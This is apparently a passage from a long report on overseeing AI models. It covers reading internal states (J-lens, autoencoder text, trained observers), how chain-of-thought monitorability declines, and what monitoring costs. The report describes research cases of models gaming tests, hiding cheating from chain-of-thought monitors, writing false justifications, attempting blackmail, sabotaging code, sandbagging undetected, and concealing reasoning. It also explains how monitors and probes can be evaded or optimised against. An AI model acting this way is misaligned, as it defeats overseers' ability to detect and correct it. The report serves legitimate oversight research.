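which is the average effect that a small change to the activation at token t has on the model's last layer, at that token and all later ones, over 1,000 varied texts. Combining J_ℓ with the model's vocabulary gives one direction in the activations for each token, the direction that makes the model more likely to say it at some point. An overseer then gets a ranked list of words for any activation. The averaging matters because it picks out what the model is generally ready to say, and not a quirk of one prompt.

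At any moment, only about 25 of these directions were active above chance. Together they never explained more than a tenth of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, argue that 25 is an overestimate because many of the words are facets of the same idea. Anthropic's further analyses support this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and only one or two at any single layer.

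This small part has a lot of influence. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". The J-lens shows "spider" while the model is computing the answer, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer changed to "6".

They then compared the J-lens part of a concept with the rest of its representation in the activations. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another. The J-lens part held only 6–7% of the variance in the concept's representation, but swapping that part alone brought the new choice into the model's top five answers 59% of the time. Swapping the other 93% or so did this only 5% of the time. On questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about spiders,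 swapping the J-lens part changed the answer 61% of the time, and swapping the rest changed it 28% of the time. This is the clearest evidence that variance explained is a poor guide to what caused an answer.

For some kinds of decision, the part a model can put into words may be small enough for a short report to cover and also be roughly the part that matters. But other experiments in the paper found behaviour that this part doesn't control.

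In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction in its internal states for the French one. The model said the passage was in French when asked, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when the researchers asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Continuing the passage required information about its language, but the model wasn't using the version it would report. An overseer who relied on the report would have been wrong about the cause of the Spanish text, even though the report came directly from the model's internal states.

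Asking a model for a report can also change the internal states it reports on. A model must track how many characters it has written to break lines of text at the right width. While the model was continuing a text, the J-lens showed no such count, and changing the number directions did not affect where the lines broke. When the researchers asked for the count, numbers appeared in the J-lens and the model's answer depended on them. An explanation given on request may therefore accurately describe how the model handled the request, but not how it produced the behaviour in question.

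Dehaene and Naccache compare this with people, who often give fluent but fictitious accounts of their own mental processes. They cite Claude's schoolbook description of how it had added two numbers as a similar case, and say the phenomenon still needs to be better documented in language models.

NLA text supports the reconstruction of 60–80% of an activation's variance, so the figure of a tenth doesn't mean that text can describe only a tenth of an activation. The two figures measure different things. NLA text can describe grammar, format and other background that the model would not bring up, and the reconstructor adds a lot of information that the text doesn't contain. The J-lens measures what the model is ready to say, and only for ideas that fit into a single token, so Gurnee and colleagues believe it misses part of what the model could report.

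Finding information in an activation doesn't show that the model used it. The J-lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates whether or not the task depended on that direction. Li and colleagues trained probes to recognise the steps of a model's reasoning about security flaws. The probes did well, but classifiers that read only the text did too, so the activations may just have reflected that the model had read its own reasoning. In both studies, the researchers had to change the activations to learn anything about causes.

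### Tracing the computation step by step

A more ambitious report would set out the computation as a series of steps from the input to the answer. Anthropic's circuit tracing attempts this by producing an attribution graph, which links recognisable patterns in the activations by how strongly each one appears to influence the next. This method confirmed the early calculation of 491.

In 2025, Anthropic said that understanding a single attribution graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's total computation. Its researchers got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so readers can easily overestimate how often the method works.

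More people can now use the method because Anthropic (2025) released software for open models and a website where anyone can generate and explore graphs. Investigators can also start with NLA text or a J-lens reading, which take far less skill to interpret, and save the graph for testing a particular idea. That should reduce the number of graphs they need, but it doesn't make an individual graph more complete or show that one is quicker to understand. A chain of thought can run to thousands of words, so a step-by-step account of a long piece of work remains a distant goal.

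### Training a model to report on itself

All of these methods look for information that training left in the activations by accident. A developer could instead train a model to answer questions about its own behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests this with the open model Qwen3.6-27B.

The researchers gave the model an extra role, the "observer", alongside its usual role as an assistant. The observer runs on the same weights and can draw on the activations that produced the assistant's reply. Its answers stay out of the assistant's context, so the questioning doesn't affect what the assistant does next. Training had two stages:

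1. The observer learned to answer questions about what the assistant was about to do, or why it had just done something. For the second kind, the researchers secretly told the assistant to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to work this out without seeing the instruction.
2. The observer learned to reason about harder questions, such as how a reply would change if someone edited the prompt. The researchers sampled the assistant's real replies to the edited prompt and rewarded the observer for giving accurate probabilities.

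Throughout, a further training step kept the assistant close to its original behaviour, so that the observer would still be learning to describe the original model.

The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of misconduct it hadn't trained on, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

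| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| The same training applied to the assistant | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A model trained to answer questions about activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

To test whether access to the model's own workings explained the result, the researchers gave the same training data to two larger models that did not share Qwen's weights. These scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The comparison supports the idea that a model can have information about itself that an outsider can't easily get. But the support is limited, because both models also did worse than the ordinary outside monitor, which had no such training, so something other than missing access probably lowered their scores.

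The observer's lead also depends on how it answers. Its score of 0.907 comes from the probabilities it assigns to fixed answers, without reasoning. When it reasoned before stating a probability, it scored 0.823, roughly level with an outside model that did the same. An overseer who wants an explanation as well as a verdict may therefore lose much of the advantage. The tests also left out the assistant's chain of thought, which would have helped the outside monitors.

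The training rewards answers that agree with the assistant's behaviour, so the observer's answers are good evidence of what the assistant did or would do, which is what matters for monitorability. Faithfulness requires the answers to reflect the computation behind the behaviour, and the scores don't establish whether they do. The observer has access to the whole conversation and can draw conclusions from it that the assistant never drew. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this concern about follow-up questions in general, and regard it as a reason to prefer an NLA, which receives only one activation at a time.

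Unexpectedly, every other method also became better on average at catching the assistant's misconduct after the training. If that holds for larger models, a developer might use this kind of training even if overseers never consulted the observer.

### Should a model have to write everything down?

Some researchers would instead limit models to computation that appears in their chain of thought. If every step appeared there, overseers wouldn't need NLAs or lenses.

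A readable report can't record all the computation behind a decision. The model produces each token of reasoning through a pass through all its layers, which the text doesn't record. Describing that pass would take more tokens, each requiring another pass. The experiment with Spanish text suggests that much of this computation is routine work that the model couldn't describe anyway.

Requiring a model to write out its reasoning could also make the evidence worse. A model sometimes has its answer before it writes anything, as it may with an easy factual question. Any reasoning it then wrote would be a justification composed afterwards, and overseers would have no simple way to tell it from reasoning that helped produce the answer.

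These objections are much weaker against a modest version of the idea, which is to have models write out long and difficult reasoning where possible. Gurnee and colleagues found some support for it. When they suppressed the strongest J-lens directions in Sonnet 4.5 as it worked on school mathematics problems, its performance suffered much less if it wrote out its steps than if it had to answer at once. They suggest that the written steps held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to carry internally. If so, writing out the steps can put some of those results in text, where people can read them without special tools.

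Even if a readable report can't carry the full cause of a decision, for now it makes more sense for overseers to use both reports and activations than to rely on activations alone, particularly as the two fail in different ways. Activations are the computation itself, but people can read them only through tools, and the available tools introduce false details, cover only a fraction of the computation, or take hours to interpret.

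### Enough of the cause to act on

An overseer rarely needs a list of every cause. A report can support a correction if it contains the information the correction depends on. Developers who run a safety test, for instance, need to know whether the model behaves well partly because it has recognised the test. They can act on that information without knowing the other causes.

In the blackmail test, Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to find 28 words and word fragments that indicated the scenario was artificial, such as "fake" and "fictional", and removed the matching directions from Sonnet 4.5's activations. The share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs with the directions in place, and in 13 without them.

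The experiment leaves most of the decision unexplained. The model still refused in the other 167 runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, and removing 28 directions may have affected more than one belief. But the experiment shows developers that recognising the test helped keep the model from blackmail, so the original score of zero was too reassuring.

The same approach can help find a hidden aim. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's researchers trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the J-lens list at the start of its replies included "secretly" and "fraud", while an unmodified model's list had no such words. A few words like these can't explain how the sabotage works, but they are enough to justify holding the model back for investigation.

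One difficulty with this defence of partial reports is that an overseer has to know what to ask. The lead on the Russian replies came from open-ended NLA text, not from a specific question about the activations. The wording of a narrow question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained models to answer specific questions about activations, and simple rewording changed their scores by up to 10% in either direction. One of these models, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names. It is therefore better to use open-ended text to find a question, then answer it with an experiment that changes the prompt or the activations.

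Partial reports also serve some overseers better than others. A difference across 180 runs is enough for someone redesigning a test, but a court can't use it to determine why the model refused on a particular occasion.

To keep such claims within their evidence, Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about a model's reasoning should state what the claim covers and what they examined, then mark each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. In the rigged-tool case, "the model calculated 491 before it used the tool" would count as supported, because two methods agree on it. "The model did not plan to deceive the user" would count as assumed, because it depends on the researchers' interpretation of one kind of NLA text.

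## Will internal states stay readable as models change and overseers act on them?

A chain of thought is good evidence only while nothing rewards the model for making it look good. A developer who sees bad reasoning and trains the model to stop writing it can create that reward. The model may then stop misbehaving, or it may keep misbehaving and write something else. OpenAI tested which would happen in an experiment in early 2025.

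### Penalising bad reasoning

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) studied an agent of the same class as the company's o1 and o3-mini models. The agent received partly written software and had to get it to pass all the unit tests (small automatic checks that code works). It could write working code or cheat by tampering with the tests. Another model, GPT-4o, monitored the agent.

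At first the researchers only monitored the agent. A monitor that read its chain of thought as well as its actions caught far more cheating than one that saw only the actions. During training, the agent discovered two tricks that worked in nearly every task. Staff noticed each one and fixed the bugs that allowed it, which lowered the cheating rate without putting pressure on the chain of thought.

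The researchers then tried something more direct. They lowered the agent's reward whenever its chain of thought triggered the monitor. In simplified form, training now pushed the agent to maximise

R = R_task − λ·M(c)

where R_task is the reward for passing the tests, c is the chain of thought, M(c) is how suspicious the monitor finds it, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An agent can keep M(c) low by not cheating, or by cheating without writing anything the monitor recognises. The formula treats these the same.

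The penalised agent cheated less than an unpenalised one and solved more tasks honestly, but it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of it. In one published example, the agent discusses several ideas about a bug in its chain of thought, then edits a test so that it can't fail. OpenAI notes that this kind of cheating was possible only because the monitor in this part of the experiment saw nothing but the chain of thought. So the result shows that the chain of thought lost its value as evidence, but not that the agent had become impossible to catch.

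Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor flags 95% of cheating runs and no honest ones. An honest run is then 20 times as likely as a cheating run to produce a clean chain of thought (1 ÷ 0.05). If training cuts the share of cheating runs flagged to 5%, the ratio falls to about 1.05 (1 ÷ 0.95), and an overseer learns almost nothing from a clean chain of thought.

OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought. If users need to see tidy reasoning, a separate model can summarise it. OpenAI also found that light pressure could make a model both more capable and better behaved. But a developer would struggle to tell when the model began concealing its reasoning, because the pressure acts on the text that would normally reveal the concealment.

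A model's written reasoning can become misleading even when training rewards only the answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Anthropic's researchers rewarded models in 2025 for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and did not mention the hint.

### Why models write readable reasoning at all

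Korbak and colleagues argued in July 2025 that a chain of thought is informative partly because long reasoning has to pass through text. They add that the worst harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights unnoticed, would probably need a lot of planning. If so, models depend most on written reasoning when attempting these harms.

The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This protection is weaker because the habit came from training, and more training can change it.

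The same paper lists several ways a model's reasoning could stop being readable. A developer might train directly on the chain of thought, as in OpenAI's experiment. Training the answer to please a grader can also change the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) that scores only results does not reward a model for keeping its reasoning in plain English. And new architectures might remove the need for written reasoning by letting a model reason at length without producing tokens.

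None of this had progressed very far by the end of 2025. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper that presented OpenAI's 13 evaluations, described most frontier models as "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable".

### From 15% to 61%

CoT controllability, which is how often a model can change its chain of thought on instruction, could warn overseers before chains of thought become unreliable. A model that can't keep a particular word out of its reasoning when asked probably can't keep a bad intention out either.

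In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, which tests whether models can follow instructions about their reasoning. It pairs more than 13,000 problems from existing benchmarks with an instruction such as using only lowercase letters in the reasoning. Researchers ran it on 13 models. Among current frontier models, the share of chains of thought that followed the instruction ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher top score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's range probably leaves that model out because it was already old.

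Misunderstood instructions did not cause the failures. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, flagged the mistake in its own text, and then used the word four more times. Models controlled their final answers much better, scoring between 37.8% and 69.3%.

OpenAI also found that larger open models scored higher, while longer reasoning lowered the score. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but admitted that nobody knew why it was low or whether it would stay low. The company began to publish the score with each new model as an early warning.

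The score rose sharply within six months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these results for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures aren't directly comparable to the March range because they cover only question-answering tasks and one band of lengths, and short chains of thought are easier to control. The comparison between the three models is still fair, but it may understate the practical change because Astra also tends to write less.

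In one published example, researchers asked models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything else. The two older models reasoned about the question anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by a window, then answered correctly. The question is easy and factual, so Astra didn't need to write anything to answer it, but a person reading what it wrote would have learned nothing about where the answer came from.

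Controllability is only a warning sign, so direct measurements of monitorability matter more. OpenAI ran its monitorability evaluations on Astra without encouraging it to hide anything. Astra's chains of thought were less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and sometimes none. The gap narrowed when the researchers compared longer texts, but it remained on two tests. In one of them, which used health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's answers mentioned influences like the patient's opinion more often.

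OpenAI also instructed Astra to carry out sabotage tasks in a simulated copy of the company's systems without being caught. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought, but it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor, designed for the test, that could also read its actions. When Astra deliberately underperformed on tests, however, it could evade even monitors built to detect this. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so it suggests the risk is mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

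*Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay from September 2026, disputes that last step. A task may require written reasoning without requiring any that looks incriminating, so the limit on what Astra can do unnoticed could be higher than OpenAI implies. The argument seems logically sound, but the essay doesn't measure how much higher the limit might be.

More text doesn't always help the monitor, either. Exame reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI published the result without explaining it or giving the number of records. The Institute suggests that models from one family may share blind spots. A plausible justification might also persuade an otherwise suspicious monitor. Developers should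 test whether adding the chain of thought improves a given monitor before relying on it.

### The argument over Astra's architecture

When Astra launched, The Information reported that the model used a technique called recurrent depth, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of its development. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that recurrent depth sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model uses some layers twice or more before it writes anything. A model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, while needing less memory.

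Korbak and colleagues' necessity argument explains the connection with monitoring. If a problem takes S sequential steps and a model can do at most D of them per token, the model has to write at least S/D tokens. When S is 10,000 and D is 100, the minimum is 100 tokens. Looping every layer twice doubles D and halves the minimum to 50. Looping every layer 100 times reduces it to one, which could leave no written reasoning for overseers to read.

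Critics were mainly worried about the later stages of that progression. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said that Astra's reported design "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He was reacting to the news report and acknowledged that the looping seemed limited, but he worried that OpenAI or a competitor would increase it. The investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, and he thought that models reasoning in activations would have greatly undermined their work. Buck Shlegeris similarly said that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively.

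Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Under the simple model above, doubling the depth would at most halve the minimum amount of text. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report "very bad if true", said Pachocki's reply was great news. He now saw only a minor increase, but still urged companies to go no further.

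The two sides agree on more than the argument suggests. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' paper, which asked developers to measure and report monitorability (the EU's code of practice has since made this a formal filing). In September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on CoT monitoring was "progressively diminishing". The two sides disagree about the cause of this decline.

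OpenAI attributes the decline mostly to Astra being more capable. Tomek Korbak, who then worked there, said the company did not think architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought was responsible. Pachocki added that reasoning now mixes with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and that developers have to supervise many of those messages. This makes it harder to separate text that training may shape from text it should leave alone.

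*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that the looping is modest but doubts that capability explains the whole drop in monitorability. Its main evidence is a UK AI Security Institute test of how hard a mathematics problem Astra can solve without a chain of thought, with difficulty measured by the time a human would need. The essay puts the result expected from Astra's general ability at 5 to 9 minutes, but the actual result was about 30. However, the expected range is one outsider's estimate, and the Institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The essay also notes that monitorability fell most on tests where a model's reasoning could count against it. That pattern is consistent with accidental pressure on the chain of thought, which the essay says has happened at Anthropic, but doesn't establish that such pressure caused the drop.

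Outsiders can therefore rely on OpenAI's published measurements for the decline itself. An anonymous source first revealed the looping, and Pachocki's factor of two is a company statement that outsiders can't check. Critics are inferring how much each cause contributed, and OpenAI had not published a breakdown when it gave its own view. OpenAI's explanation is more worrying because developers can reverse a design choice but don't want to give up capability.

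Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the 2025 paper's first two authors. According to Understanding AI, the researchers link their dismissal to their efforts to preserve monitorability. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising safety concerns.

### What makes a chain of thought less informative

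OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) is a fuller study of the causes. It examines pretraining (the first stage, when a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data that other models generated. Since monitorability is hard to measure at every stage, the researchers used two stand-ins: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control one.

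Better pretraining raised the first. Researchers measure its quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text more accurately. For a text of N tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced new mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. A model that predicts this well has to work out more before it writes each token, which would explain why it can also solve more problems without writing anything.

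Some architectural changes had the same effect. This supports part of the critics' argument, but it doesn't show how much the looping in Astra mattered.

Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. The March result for reinforcement learning was the opposite, but it came from one 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics and evidently did not carry over to OpenAI's largest models. Korbak had already said in September that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with its predecessors. Overseers should probably be cautious about any reassurance from a small model.

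OpenAI calls both measures "imperfect proxies" because a model that can answer without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and one that can alter its reasoning on request may never do so unasked. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitors. OpenAI still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they improve. GPT-6 Astra's results support this, since its direct monitorability scores fell as both proxies rose. Further support comes from OpenAI's statement, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests.

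In a later post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity is associated with a greater ability to work without a chain of thought, and asks all frontier developers to publish this relationship for their own models. If the relationship holds generally, developers face an awkward choice, because the aim of pretraining is to lower perplexity. They could accept a monitorability tax, which means using more computation or losing some performance to make a model easier to monitor. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, until something can replace chain-of-thought monitors.

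Training might also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for writing reasoning from which its answer can be predicted. This increases I(C; Y), the mutual information between the chain of thought C and the output Y. The method uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad reasoning, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy a particular judge. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case through training against a monitor.

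This is promising and shows that the advice against training on the chain of thought needn't be absolute. But a high I(C; Y) requires only that the text and the answer match. A model that settled on an answer first and then wrote an argument for it would also score well. The method may therefore improve monitorability more than faithfulness.

### Do activations escape the same pressure?

If chains of thought become less useful, overseers could rely more on activations. OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring, among other alternatives. This is worth trying because a model has to compute its answer even when it doesn't write out its reasoning. Looping moves computation from the text into the activations, where a probe could still find it. Developers also normally train probes and NLAs on a model whose weights stay fixed, so building the tool doesn't change the model.

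This protection disappears if the developer trains the model on the readings. If a probe's score replaces M(c) in the earlier formula, training will favour whatever lowers that score. A simple probe measures a single direction among thousands, so the score can fall while the behaviour and the information behind it remain. The pressure could be even stronger than it is on text, because software can calculate exactly how each weight affects a probe's score, whereas a penalty on written reasoning comes only after the model has produced it.

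Choosing between models produces a milder version of this effect. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, all with the same fault, and checks them with a tool that misses the fault 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one version passes the check, and the developer will want to release that one. To guard against this, a developer could reserve one kind of reading for a final check and keep it out of training and selection.

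Models may also have some deliberate control over their activations. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could think of a sport on request, and its choice was present in its activations. This doesn't show whether a model can keep an idea out of its activations, and a safety case would need evidence on that.

A probe's weights and threshold are specific to one model, so a developer has to check them again after further training. In a looped model, the same layer produces a new activation for the same token on each pass, so someone would also have to find out which pass to read.

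*Understanding AI* concludes that research into models' internal workings has yielded few practical techniques for supervising behaviour. That is a little harsh, given that Google already runs probes on its public Gemini models. But those probes look for known kinds of misuse, and the audits with planted and natural faults showed that finding an unexpected motive is much harder.

Activations may not be a fully independent backup to chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring. When Bakker and Anwar trained ordinary models to write more informative reasoning, both probes and CoT monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses, possibly because a model that spells out its reasoning also represents it more clearly in its activations as it processes its own text. If so, shorter chains of thought could make probes less accurate too.

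## How much delay and computation does reading internal states add?

Even if internal states stay readable, a person or a program still has to read them, which takes time and computing power. How much it takes depends on who or what reads them, how much of the model's work the reader covers, and whether the model has to wait for the reader to finish.

### Checking before an action or after it

Checking each action before it takes effect lets an overseer stop harmful ones, but it delays harmless ones too. If an agent takes n actions in sequence and each check takes d seconds, the task takes n × d seconds longer. For an agent that makes 200 tool calls, a three-second automated check on each adds ten minutes. A ten-minute human review of each adds more than 33 hours, a delay that few people would accept.

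Sending only some actions to the slower reader reduces the delay. Suppose the automated check sends 1% of actions to a person. The average delay is then 3 + 0.01 × 600 = 9 seconds per action, or half an hour for the whole task. The person examines two actions on average, which account for two-thirds of that time.

If the overseer checks afterwards, the agent carries on working in the meantime. This adds no delay, but it leaves a period of exposure in which a misbehaving agent can continue:

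exposure = time to detect + time to review + time to respond

Detection ends when a monitor raises an alert, review ends when someone decides that the alert is real, and response ends when the agent has stopped. The number of actions at risk is then

actions at risk = exposure × action rate

Suppose detection takes 15 minutes, review 10 and response 5. An agent that acts every ten seconds will take 180 actions in that half hour, and a hundred such agents will take 18,000.

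This figure is an upper limit on how much can happen, but it doesn't measure harm. Staff can reverse 180 edits to a draft, but they can't recall one email containing a customer's passwords, so it makes sense to check irreversible actions in advance and most others afterwards. The sum also applies only if the monitor catches the problem. If it doesn't, the exposure lasts until something else reveals it.

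### What each reader costs

A probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations, and the probe only multiplies them by its weights. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations, more than 20,000 times as many.

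The classifier figure uses a standard rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token. By the same rule, Gemma itself needs about 54 billion operations per token, which gives a common scale for comparing readers. For a 5,000-token response, and taking an NLA's text as 500 tokens per activation, the costs are roughly as follows:

| Reader | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Probe on every token | 0.0007% of the model's own computation |
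| 4-billion-parameter classifier reading everything | 15% |
| Monitor as large as the model, reading everything | 100% |
| NLA on 50 sampled tokens | 500% |
| NLA on every token, at one layer | 50,000% |
| Person reading the response once | about 16 minutes |

Kramár and colleagues likewise warn that monitoring everything with a comparably capable model could double the cost. The increase is often smaller because a monitor mostly reads, and a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. A monitor that reasons at length before giving its verdict costs more, since it also has to write out its reasoning.

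The NLA is the only automated reader in the table that costs more than the work it examines, even on a small sample.

### Published overheads

Anthropic has released figures for two generations of a system that blocks help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first, which used separate language models to screen requests and answers and did not read internal states. Cunningham and colleagues report that it added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use in practice.

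The 2026 version runs a probe on the model's activations as it writes, and sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier. The cost of any two-stage system like this is

C = c₁ + q·c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ is the cost of the second, and q is the share of traffic that reaches the second stage. In an intermediate design, the first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second. Taking c₂ as 1, the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. A probe makes c₁ almost zero. Lowering q from 10% to 5.5% then nearly halves what is left. The intermediate design cost 27.8% as much as the original, so the new one should cost about 27.8 × 0.23 × 0.55 ≈ 3.5% as much, which is the figure the paper reports.

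That 3.5% is a share of the old system's overhead, not of the model's own computation. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old system for this comparison. If their version also adds 23%, the new system adds about 0.8% to the computation needed to run the model.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or 500 a day at a million queries a day, compared with the 0.38% reported for the original. But the rebuilt version of the original refused only 0.073%, and the intermediate design refused 0.036%. The probe saved a great deal of computation but may have caused slightly more refusals than the intermediate design.

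Kramár and colleagues at Google trained probes to recognise prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash at this task and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The researchers also tried using the probe's answer when its score was very high or very low and sending the cases in between to Flash. One version of this combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

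These figures for running a probe exclude the work of building one that is reliable in use. Training on long prompts took more than ten times as much computation as training on short ones, so the researchers looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. A probe that averages its score over every token can miss harmful content in a long prompt, because 50 harmful tokens in a prompt of 50,000 are only a thousandth of what it averages. The researchers' alternative keeps only the highest-scoring tokens. It did better on long prompts, but they say that conversations with several turns and attempts to trick the model remain unsolved problems.

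Both companies were looking for known kinds of misuse by users. Monitoring an agent for its own misconduct seems to take more computation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored, with large differences between tasks. At that rate, about one chip in six would be used for monitoring. The estimate comes from the company that pays for the monitoring, but it is probably a better guide to the computation needed for serious oversight of agents than the figure for a probe alone.

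### A million traces a day

Computation becomes cheaper as hardware and software improve, but human attention doesn't. Suppose a monitor checks a million traces a day, where a trace is the full record of one task, and that:

- 1 in 100,000 is harmful, which makes 10 a day;
- the monitor detects 90% of these, giving 9 true alerts;
- it also flags 0.1% of the harmless traces, giving about 1,000 false alarms.

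Reviewers therefore receive about 1,009 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, that is 168 hours of work, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the alerts will be real, and one harmful trace a day will not reach the reviewers.

The reviewers' workload depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. If the monitor caught all ten harmful traces, reviewers would have one more alert to read. If it raised a tenth as many false alarms, they would have about 109 alerts to read, which would take about 18 hours.

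Having too few reviewers also lengthens exposure. With 20 people instead of 21, the team can do only 160 of the 168 hours of review needed each day, so the backlog grows by 8 hours daily. After a month, a new alert waits a day and a half before anyone opens it, even if the monitor raised it within minutes. Reviewers can read the most alarming cases first, which helps as long as the monitor ranks them well.

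A second automated reader can shrink the queue. Suppose it examines the 1,009 alerts and passes on 95% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones. That leaves about 29 alerts and less than five hours of human work. Overall detection falls from 90% to about 86%, so the team misses about one more harmful trace every two days. These figures assume that the two readers don't tend to misjudge the same harmless traces. Some evidence supports combining a probe with a separate classifier in this way. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two ranked attempted attacks less similarly than a pair of separate classifiers did.

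Real queues can be much shorter than in this example. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports OpenAI's figures for five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. Out of tens of millions of traces, about 1,000 produced alerts that needed human review, and none reached the highest severity. That is about seven alerts a day, which would take a little over an hour to review at ten minutes each. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own tests.

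A short queue is reassuring only if the monitor rarely misses anything, and these figures don't include its miss rate. A developer can always shorten the queue by raising the alert threshold, so comparing two monitors requires both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate at the same threshold.

### Response times at OpenAI

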